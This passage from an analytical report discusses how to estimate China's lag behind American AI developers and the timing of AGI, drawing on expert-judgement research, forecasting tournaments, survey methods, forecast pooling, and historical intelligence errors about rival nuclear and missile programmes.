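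Published papers and models are a useful sign for now, because Chinese developers normally publish so much that a sudden silence would stand out, but that could change. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that Chinese laboratories report no government pressure to stop publishing their models, but that Beijing was reportedly considering restricting exports of the most advanced ones. If a new rule stopped every laboratory from publishing, silence from any one of them would be much weaker evidence of hidden work.

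The size of the suspected project matters most. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 3% chance that a rival has a small hidden project and a 2% chance that it has a large one. A search would find the small project 10% of the time and the large one 95% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the analyst should lower those chances to 2.8% for the small project and 0.1% for the large one. The small project would probably be years from building AGI by itself. It would be much more dangerous if it stole a finished AGI model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

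## How much weight to give expert judgement

The calculations about hidden projects began with a belief, such as a 5% chance that a secret project exists. Satellites can't supply that number, so someone has to judge it. Someone also has to judge when AGI will arrive and how Beijing would respond to an American slowdown. Experts differ by decades about AGI and rarely put numbers on Beijing's intentions, so anyone estimating a rival's chances has to decide whom to believe and how much.

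### When experience helps

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein approached intuition from opposite directions. Kahneman studied how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. When they examined their disagreement, they found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they conclude that intuition becomes a skill only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through practice and feedback.

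Experienced nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. Sick infants show early signs, and a nurse soon learns whether she was right. A stock trader has plenty of practice but few reliable cues, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it.

Forecasters of world politics do badly too. Philip Tetlock studied them for some fifteen years and found that highly educated and experienced experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the subject rather than the experts, arguing that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. To illustrate, they ask what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in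 Decision Making* that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise is real but develops only under identifiable conditions.

Nobody has had the feedback needed to become an expert on when AGI will arrive. No one has watched it happen, so no one has learned which signs come before it. The RAND review that ThinkTankWeekly summarised makes the same point about AI researchers, who know the technology well but have no track record on AGI. On narrower questions, some people do get feedback:

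| Question | How forecasters learn whether they were right | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| What will the next Chinese model score on a given test? | Testers run it | Weeks or months |
| How many chips will Huawei make? | Trade records and sales give a rough answer | A year or more |
| What will Beijing do about a goal in its five-year plan? | Budgets and new rules appear | Several years |
| When will AGI arrive? | They haven't yet | Unknown |

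Professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature than hail. Amodei knows what Anthropic's unreleased models can do, but that gives him no special knowledge of what Beijing intends. Chan can read a Chinese policy document much better than most AI researchers, but that doesn't help him estimate when AGI will arrive.

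It makes sense to ask each expert only about the part of the question they know. Penn State's *Expert Judgments*, a guide to collecting expert opinion, recommends splitting complex judgements into simpler ones and keeping technical judgements separate from value judgements.

Weighing experts' judgement separately on each part of the question can change the estimate greatly. Suppose someone who tests AI models gives AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2030, and China a 20% chance of having it by then if anyone does. The tester's overall figure for China is 10%. A China specialist gives AGI only a 10% chance of existing by 2030, but China an 80% chance of having it too if it does, for an overall figure of 8%. Averaging the two overall figures gives 9%, which hides the experts' disagreement on both parts. If the tester is the better judge of AI progress and the specialist is the better judge of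 China, the estimate should be 50% × 80%, or 40%. If each is right only about the other's subject, it should be 10% × 20%, or 2%.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply mainly to intuition. Epoch's forecast of Huawei's output is instead a chain of explicit steps, from memory stocks to factory yields. An outsider can dispute any step, so the forecast depends less on the forecasters' instincts.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who felt patients' tongues to confirm his hunch that they were about to develop typhoid. He was often right, because he was infecting them with his unwashed hands. An adviser who warned of China's drive to make its own chips may be in a similar position, since American restrictions then sped up that drive.

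### Choosing between two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers what a layperson can do when two experts disagree about something the layperson can't assess directly. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what others think of their competence (including their credentials), their interests, and their past records.

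A layperson often can't tell whether a technical argument is sound. Goldman suggests watching how each side responds to objections, because an expert who keeps answering them while the opponent never does probably knows more. Someone who has never heard of item response theory can still see that CAISI has a good answer to the charge of rigging its comparison, because it chose its tests in advance. But Goldman warns that a quick and polished reply may show only that the speaker is a trained debater.

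Credentials are less useful here than in medicine, because they certify knowledge of AI or of China rather than skill at forecasting either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the full report of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, describes its respondents as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill.

Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence of how far to trust them. Laypeople can use these records because they can often check a prediction later, even if only a specialist could have made it. In his example, only a specialist in 2000 could say whether a solar eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Laypeople can also check forecasts of AI test scores, usually within a few years.

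### How the forecasters have done

One large set of such forecasts dates from 2022, before ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a contest that ran from June to October that year. The 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. The contest rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

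Both groups expected much slower progress in AI than there was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that they had assigned to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
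| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but two climate questions cast doubt on whether expertise was the reason, because climate experts were further off than superforecasters on both. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and climate experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and climate experts 0.60 million.

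Specialists in both AI and climate technology were more optimistic than the superforecasters about technical progress in their fields. Their forecasts were less wrong than the superforecasters' on AI but more wrong on climate technology. The AI experts may have done better because they understand AI better, or because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field and AI happened to progress quickly.

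Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The choice of questions favored these rules somewhat, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, it seems wise to start from a trend, which for China's lag means Epoch's trend lines, and ask experts for reasons to depart from it.

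Later forecasts show the same tendency to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers as well as superforecasters. Its members predicted the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from results since then, including one by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's forecast of 2030 for eight-hour software tasks also suggests this, since it is much later than METR's trend implies.

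In the 2022 tournament, the people who did best on short-term questions didn't agree about the distant future, so they had no shared view for others to adopt. The correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Giving the more accurate forecasters extra weight would therefore hardly have changed the group's view of those risks. Short-term skill may still help with long-term questions, but nobody can test that until the answers are known.

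More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts surveys show how much researchers' answers depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, a random half of the respondents named the years by which machines that beat people at every task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that such machines would be feasible in 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% point was 17 years away for the group that named years and 34 years away for the group that gave probabilities. They don't know which wording produces better forecasts, so they gave the two equal weight.

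Respondents saw one wording or the other at random, so the 17-year difference can't be due to one group knowing more than the other. The difference is larger than the 13-year change in the survey's combined date between 2022 and 2023.

The gap between tasks and occupations is larger, and it has persisted. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers in 2016 estimated that machines would be able to do every task in 45 years and every occupation in 122. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports dates of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, which are still 56 years apart.

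Grace and colleagues suggest several causes for the difference between the two sets of answers. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and may have pictured the physical work. They may also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to.

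Some answers suggest that respondents don't work out the general forecast from its parts. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for 32 specific tasks moved an average of one year earlier, while the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose computer and mathematical work, which is roughly their own field.

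The date also depends on who replies. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia gave much earlier dates than North Americans, and in 2023 their date was still 11 years earlier than everyone else's. The fourth survey went to 19,874 addresses, and about one in ten recipients replied. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it took the addresses from.

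Changing the wording of a survey question can move the median date by 17 years or more, so the median can't settle an argument about a lag of eight months. It is more useful for showing how uncertain informed people are and whether their views are changing.

### Should past errors be corrected?

If forecasters keep underestimating AI, it seems reasonable to move their dates earlier, but it is hard to decide by how much. The 2022 tournament gives less guidance on this than its table appears to. If the four AI outcomes were independent, a superforecaster with the group's views would have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and an expert about 1 in 500, found by multiplying the separate probabilities. Errors that large would mean something was badly wrong with their forecasts.

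But the outcomes were closely related, because all four depended on language models improving faster than expected. If the least likely outcome had guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would have been 2.3% by the superforecasters' estimates and 8.6% by the experts'. That looks like one bad surprise, which even a good forecaster has now and then. The outcomes were in fact somewhere between independent and fully dependent, so the right correction to the forecasts also lies between what those two assumptions would suggest.

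Repeated revisions in the same direction are another reason to adjust an expert forecast. A forecaster who uses all the evidence should be as likely to revise a date later as earlier. Anyone who expects next year's forecast to be earlier has a reason to make this year's earlier. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date for machines that can do every task moved from 2061 to 2060, then to 2047, then to 2042. Three revisions in the same direction suggest a pattern, but the first was only one year, and the Metaculus median has moved sharply in both directions.

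Suppose AI milestones have been arriving in half the time the institute's panel expected. If AGI comes this century, the panel puts it in 2050, 24 years after 2026. Halving the wait would give 2038. But the panel's errors were about tests, and a model can pass a test early without being ready to do every job early. Someone who thinks half of the error (measured as a ratio) carries over to AGI would multiply 24 by the square root of one half, which gives about 17 years, or 2043. A cautious forecaster might use 2043 but keep 2050 well inside the range.

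A correction like this applies to T, the leader's date. It gives little reason to change L, the rival's lag, because forecasters who underestimated American models in 2022 underestimated the whole field. Moving an AGI forecast from 2050 to 2043 raises the probability that China will have AGI by 2045, but not the probability that China will be first.

The correction can be a single number when there are many cases to learn from. For example, SPAR's comparison of developers' scores with independent results supports subtracting five points from a score that a developer reports for its own model. There is no comparable set of AGI forecasts.

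### What the speakers have to gain

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. When non-profit organisations paid for the research, 38% of the studies reached unfavourable conclusions about the drug. When drug companies paid, 5% did. Nearly everyone who comments on the gap between American and Chinese AI has some interest in the answer, and many have interests on both sides:

| Speaker | Aim | Which claim about China helps |
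|---|---|---|
| American laboratory | Government support, or restrictions on rivals | It is close behind |
| American laboratory | Investors and customers | It is far behind |
| Nvidia | Permission to sell chips in China | It will manage without American chips |
| American official | Credit for existing policy | It is far behind |
| American official | Less regulation | It is close behind |
| Chinese company | Investors and customers | It has caught up |
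| Chinese company | More chips | It lacks computing power |

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said in 2025 that American models were "only maybe three to six months ahead" of China's, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. A narrow lead supports his warning against excessive regulation, but his figure was fair, in line with the lag on Epoch's index that July. That lag had roughly doubled by December.

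Sacks also put Nvidia about two years ahead of Huawei. That may be a fair comparison of individual chips, but it leaves out production capacity, where Nvidia's lead is far larger.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said China was "months" behind. Google competes with Chinese developers and might want to seem safely ahead, or might want Washington to worry. His estimate is hard to check for either bias because "months" could mean two or eleven.

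Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in the same Fox Business report that America must "control the standard" by getting every country to build on American technology. Nvidia would sell many chips if Washington took this advice. But Chinese chips have taken a growing share of China's market, which gives some support to Huang's claim that China will build its own chips if it can't buy Nvidia's. This doesn't show that selling to China would keep America ahead in AI, and by the earlier formula a large sale would shorten China's lag.

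DeepSeek and CAISI gave very different figures for V4's lag, and each had a possible motive for its figure. But the choice of tests explained much of the difference, and it was possible to find that out without knowing either organization's motive.

When an expert has an interest in the answer, the claim should be checked rather than rejected, because it can still be evidence, though weaker than a neutral expert's. Suppose an American laboratory chief who wants chip controls would call China "close" 90% of the time if it were close and 60% of the time if it weren't. A listener who had put the chance that China is close at 50% should raise it to only 60% after hearing the chief say so. If a neutral tester would say "close" 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, hearing it from the tester instead should raise the same listener's estimate to 80%.

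If the chief instead says that China is far behind, the listener should lower their estimate from 50% to 20%, because the chief would rarely say this unless it were true. Justin Lin's low estimate of Chinese companies' chances of overtaking the American leaders deserves extra weight for a similar reason, unless he was arguing for more chips.

### Fear as an explanation

Qian argues that many Americans believe China is winning, or about to win, because they fear losing and not because of any measurement. She writes that since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, people have worried that benchmarks miss some hidden Chinese advantage, and have picked out evidence that fits the worry, "mistaking ambitions as achievements, resources as useful capabilities, and examples as the whole landscape". They misread government plans, cheap electricity and the return of a few famous researchers to China in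 this way.

This is a persuasive description of how people argue, but some measurements did support the fear. Fox Business cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the American lead on the MMLU test fell from 17.5% at the end of 2023 to 0.3% in 2024. On a test of reasoning with images, it fell from 13.5% to 8.1%. A model from DeepSeek outscored every American model on a harder version of MMLU. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies pointed out in the same report that AI developers, like students, can prepare for a particular test, so part of this progress may have come from such preparation. Still, people who read those results in 2025 had reason to think that China was catching up.

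Fear also doesn't show that a belief is false. Someone can accept Epoch's figure of seven months and still be afraid, because they think Chinese leadership in AI would be a disaster. A 10% chance of a disaster can justify a lot of caution. Qian herself says that the question is partly how far ahead America should be, which depends on values as well as measurements. It helps to ask the worried person for a probability before asking how bad the outcome would be.

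Qian's explanation is easier to test on individuals than on a whole country. Anyone who took the fact that Kimi K3 only narrowly trailed on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 as proof that China had caught up should have been somewhat reassured by the much wider gap in November, even allowing for the change of tests. If they ignored it, Qian is probably right about them. The same test applies to people who cite only the wide gaps.

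### Combining forecasts

After choosing whom to ask, an analyst has to combine their answers. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a large improvement, but it was no more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

There are several ways to pool forecasts. Suppose three experts put a rival's chance of reaching AGI by some date at 5%, 20% and 50%.

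- The mean is (5 + 20 + 50) / 3 = 25%.
- The median is 20%.
- To take the geometric mean of the odds, convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p). This gives 0.053, 0.25 and 1. Multiply them together, take the cube root, which is 0.236, and convert back: 0.236 / 1.236 ≈ 19%.

The mean suits an analyst who thinks that one of the experts has the right model of the world but can't tell which. The median is unaffected by how extreme the outer forecasts are. The geometric mean gives a lot of weight to forecasts near 0% or 100%. If the lowest forecast were 0.1% instead of 5%, the mean would fall only to 23% and the median would stay at 20%, but the geometric mean would drop to 6%. The geometric mean is therefore a good method only when people choose such numbers carefully, rather than using 0.1% to mean "no".

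Pooling dates raises similar problems. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's three answers and averaged the curves, so a few people who expect AGI very late can strongly affect the later part of the averaged curve. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range and suggests 2048 to 2103 for full automation. The 2023 survey's headline date for automating every occupation, 2116, falls outside that range.

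An analyst can also give more weight to experts who have proved more accurate. The best-known method comes from Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis. The organiser asks each expert the questions under study and a set of test questions whose answers the organiser already knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. There should be a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

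Over 20 test questions, the truth should fall below an expert's low value about once, between the low and middle values about nine times, between the middle and high values about nine times, and above the high value about once. Suppose one expert's counts, in that order, are 2, 8, 7 and 3. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly by luck about 27% of the time, so this expert's calibration score is 0.27. A second expert gives much narrower ranges and has counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5. This expert's score is about 0.00014, nearly 2,000 times lower.

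Cooke multiplies each expert's calibration score by a measure of how informative their ranges are, which is higher for narrower ranges, and uses the product as the expert's weight. The second expert's ranges are narrow, but not nearly enough to make up for being wrong so often. Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight.

For a rival's progress, the test questions might cover the next Chinese model's score, its release date, or Huawei's output this year. The resulting weights would be worth using to forecast the lag over the next year or two. Using them to forecast the date of AGI would be much harder to defend, because that question is very different from any in the test.

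### Experts who share a source

Counting how many experts agree can be a mistake, as Goldman shows with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a listener knows the guru's opinion, hearing it from a thousand followers adds nothing, even if the guru is usually right. A second expert's agreement is further evidence only if the second would be more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

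Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% belief that a rival is within six months of the leader, and three experts each have a separate piece of evidence that alone would raise the belief to 20%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 2.25, so all three together raise the belief to 56%. If all three experts have read the same report, they have only one piece of evidence among them, and the belief should rise only to 20%. If they have two separate sources among them, it should rise to 36%.

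Most experts are somewhere between full independence and none. If n experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

fully independent experts. Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones, and so are a thousand. AI Impacts' latest results come from 1,580 respondents, but if they have read much the same papers and been surprised by much the same models, the size of the survey does little to make its date right.

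Many forecasts of AGI rely on METR's time horizons, and many claims about China's lag rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A reader who finds the seven-month figure in five articles has still seen only one measurement. Kahneman and Klein warn that evidence that is both repetitive and thin tends to make people overconfident.

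## Earlier estimates of a rival's progress

Historians can now check American officials' past estimates of how close a rival was to a decisive technology, which nobody can yet do for forecasts of AGI. Those estimates covered the German atomic bomb, the Soviet atomic bomb, Soviet long-range missiles and Iraq's nuclear programme. The officials were badly wrong about all four, overestimating progress on some and underestimating it on others.

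### The German atomic bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms can split. Physicists who had fled Europe, among them Leo Szilard, feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a weapon. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, many people believed that Germany might be as much as two years ahead.

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped launch the American project and later speed it up. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He expected American bombs to be ready a year after that. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in his blog, Restricted Data, that Compton had no access to intelligence about German work. He assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own. He also wanted the American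 project to move faster, and the warning served that aim.

Some physical evidence suggested that Germany was working on a bomb. The New York Review of Books notes that the Germans were accumulating heavy water, and nobody could think of a use for it except in a uranium chain reaction. But a chain reaction can run a reactor as well as a bomb, and Germany's project was a modest reactor project.

Compton was right about what German physicists knew but wrong about what their government would do with it. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl write in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that Hitler decided against a large programme in the same month as Compton's warning, because his advisers expected a bomb to take three to four years and the war needed the materials and workers. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010)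 concludes that Germany was little nearer a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning.

The Allies took a long time to find out how little progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, finds it surprising how little they spied on the German project. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the project was going nowhere, because the physicist Werner Heisenberg was too easy to keep track of and there was no sign of the necessary factories. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not rely on this conclusion. He wrote in January 1944 that he first needed an explanation for Germany's early interest in the subject and for reports that it had enough uranium.

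The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers that followed the Allied armies, found much better evidence in Strasbourg in November 1944. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later wrote that captured documents proved Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even on reactors. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as adding that this was eight months before the first American test. Work on the American bomb continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, where it was designed.

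Groves's caution may have been sensible policy, since even a small chance of a German bomb was frightening, but it was a poor basis for estimating how likely that bomb was. In February 1944, after the British had reached their conclusion, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was still telling members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy".

### The Soviet atomic bomb

With the Soviet Union the error went the other way. The Soviets tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than almost anyone had predicted:

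| Date of estimate | Who made it | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves | 1952 to 1955 |
| October 1945 | Szilard | About 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960 to 1965 |
| 1946 | Physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | About 1951 |
| October 1946 | US intelligence | 1950 to 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 20 September 1949 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953 |

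The CIA issued the last of these estimates three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the case, blames analysts who had lost touch with the government's own scientific intelligence work. Other officials were already studying radioactive dust from the explosion. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only "a few months". That is roughly true if measured from mid-1950, the earliest date his agency had thought possible, but the error was 46 months if measured from the date it had called most probable.

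Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, explains that the analysts' main evidence was pre-war geological surveys, which showed little good uranium ore in the Soviet Union. But by January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany had reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviets, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only known use for so much pure calcium was making uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that Soviet reserves could not support such a programme and kept their estimate of the reserves, but the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence didn't know about.

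The analysts also erred by relying on the American timetable. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at best a small reactor like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had gone from that reactor to a bomb test in 31 months, so the same pace would give the Soviets a bomb in January 1950. The analysts called this date the "absolute lower limit", but the Soviets tested their first bomb four months earlier.

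The American pace was a bad guide partly because the Soviets were copying. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given them detailed information on the plutonium bomb. The CIA's analysts believed until at least 1950 that such spying had not helped the Soviets, but Ord and Burr both report that the spying saved them a year or two. Without it, then, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two to three years before mid-1953. Spying therefore accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of the 46-month error.

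Groves made much larger errors than Szilard, Bethe and Seitz, although he had seen more secret information than any of them. He knew that his organisation controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he had consulted the companies that built the American plants. *Industrial Hubris* (Houghton, 2014) quotes an official at the chemical company DuPont who said the Soviets would not "live long enough" to build a plant like the American one. But DuPont's president said "at least four or five years", and the president of Westinghouse thought that, with German help, the Soviets could have another kind of plant fully working in as little as three. Groves's public estimate of 15 to 20 years was far longer than either. Houghton calls his mistake mirror-imaging, because he assumed the Soviets would do the job the way the Americans had.

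Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, gives the physicists less credit than the table suggests. The shortages of uranium and industry that Groves had stressed did slow the Soviets most, but Groves had not accounted for Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to bear the cost. Physicists as a group were not reliable either. In 1948 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, expected the Soviets to have no bomb "for a long time to come", and Compton said he wouldn't be surprised if they had none before 1970.

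Gordin also found that "five years" was a popular estimate in 1945 and still popular in 1948, so the predicted date had moved from 1950 to 1953. Few of the people who gave it said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile of bombs.

### The missile gap

In December 1957, US intelligence agencies reported that the Soviet Union was giving an extremely high priority to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States. American fears that the Soviets were far ahead became known as the missile gap. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a top-secret memorandum, lists the forecasts that each agency had made in 1960. The table compares them with the agencies' joint estimate of September 1961:

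| Source | Soviet ICBMs ready in mid-1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

On the joint figures, the CIA's forecast for 1961 had been between 6 and 15 times too high. Belfield and Ruhl give a lower number of Soviet missiles, quoting Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, who remembered the 1961 estimate as exactly four Soviet ICBMs against about 40 American ones. The declassified text, the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), gives 10 to 25 launchers. Its low figure allows for the possibility that the Soviets had only a few, at their test range and perhaps at one other base. Ellsberg's number is therefore not the one the agencies estimated, though it may be close to the true number.

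The forecasts rested largely on what Soviet leaders seemed to want. By September 1961 the agencies had come to believe that those leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and wait for a better model. Meanwhile, Soviet propaganda had encouraged the impression that the force was large. The agencies had been wrong chiefly about the timing. They still thought the Soviets wanted several hundred ICBMs, and they were probably right, because a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian put the number of launchers at 205 to 235 in mid-1964.

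The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large American missile programme, made the highest forecasts. Gresham writes that before satellite photographs became available, the armed services' opinions often took precedence over the CIA's more careful work. In September 1961 the Air Force still disagreed with the joint figure and put the Soviet missile force at about 50.

A CIA (1975) essay attributes the whole dispute to a lack of information, which spies, intercepted communications and photographs ended in late 1961. Even then, the agencies believed they had good coverage of only a little over half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, so the top of their range allowed for missiles nobody had found.

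### Iraq

American intelligence made opposite errors about Iraq's nuclear programme twelve years apart. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to examine what the agencies had believed about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Its *Case Study* on Iraq reports that in November 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, analysts thought Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the war they learned that Iraq had been hiding one, had been working on several ways to enrich uranium, and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected.

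In October 2002, most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon before the end of the decade. They gave six reasons, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Four were purchases of aluminium tubes, magnets, balancing machines and machine tools. The other two were activity at suspect sites and efforts to rebuild a skilled workforce. The tubes mattered most, because Iraq could have used them in centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

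After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme after 1991. It had most likely wanted the tubes for ordinary 81-millimetre rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but American analysts had dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story.

The commission blamed the analysts for letting their suspicion of Iraq harden until they demanded proof that it had no weapons, though it did not blame them for the suspicion itself, given Iraq's record. Having missed a hidden programme once, they treated a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. Under the earlier rule for missing signs, this amounts to setting the chance of detecting a real programme near zero, so that finding nothing hardly changes the odds that one exists. Some analysts went further and counted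 evidence against their theory as support for it.

People still disagree about how far politics contributed. The commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts, but a Carnegie Endowment report says the agencies had a generally accurate picture of Iraq's nuclear programme before 2002. It points to the sudden change in their view that year and the creation of a separate intelligence unit at the Pentagon. The commission's history partly supports this account, since as late as 1997 the agencies had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted the programme. Analysts who honestly deny being pressured can still be influenced by knowing which answer their superiors expect.

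### Why the estimates went wrong

In the overestimates, analysts inferred too much from what a rival wanted or knew how to do. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a government wants a weapon, a 50% chance that it has committed the necessary resources if so, and a 50% chance that the work then succeeds by a given date. The chance that it has the weapon by then is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 23%

Someone who looks only at the government's intentions will put the probability near 90%, but an estimate still has to take them into account. Groves left them out when he judged the Soviet Union by its economy and ignored how much Stalin was willing to spend.

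Some officials also presented the worst case as the likely one. Compton's warning was conditional, but it ended by describing bombs falling in 1943. The CIA's analysts made the opposite mistake in 1947. They clearly labelled January 1950 as the worst case, but then paid more attention to a later date. Both mistakes are harder to make when an estimate gives probabilities for the worst case and the central case.

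An institution's interests can suggest which way its estimates are biased, but not whether they are right. According to Gordin, the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb early, at a time when the Air Force would be the main service delivering America's own bombs. The Navy expected it late, perhaps because it feared becoming obsolete. The Air Force's estimate was closer to the truth. The Air Force was also the most alarmed about Soviet missiles, but the Army's and Navy's missile estimates were more accurate.

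Estimates that left out copying made the Soviet Union look slower than it was. Judging China by its chips alone would be the equivalent mistake today, because it would make China look further behind than tests of its models do. Ord expects copying to matter at least as much with AI. He argues that even if a developer's security were as good as Los Alamos's, its key ideas would probably leak within two months to two years.

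New ways of observing the rival did most to correct the errors. In September 1949, an aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test on its filters. Such searches had become routine only that spring. The Alsos mission, satellites and inspectors in Iraq corrected estimates in other cases. Further analysis of old evidence helped less. Steury observes that estimates of the Soviet bomb grew more precise but less accurate between 1946 and 1949. The calcium reports are an exception, because analysts already had them and could have used them.

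Analysts can also overcorrect, as they did with Iraq after the surprise of 1991. The fear of hidden Chinese advantages that Qian describes may be another example.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Belfield and Ruhl use the German bomb and the missile gap to warn against claims of an "AI gap" with China. *Are you really in a race?*, a longer essay, uses the same two cases to warn against claims of an "AGI gap". In both cases, the rival's progress was overestimated. Someone who chose the Soviet bomb and Iraq in 1990 instead could argue just as well that rivals arrive sooner than expected.

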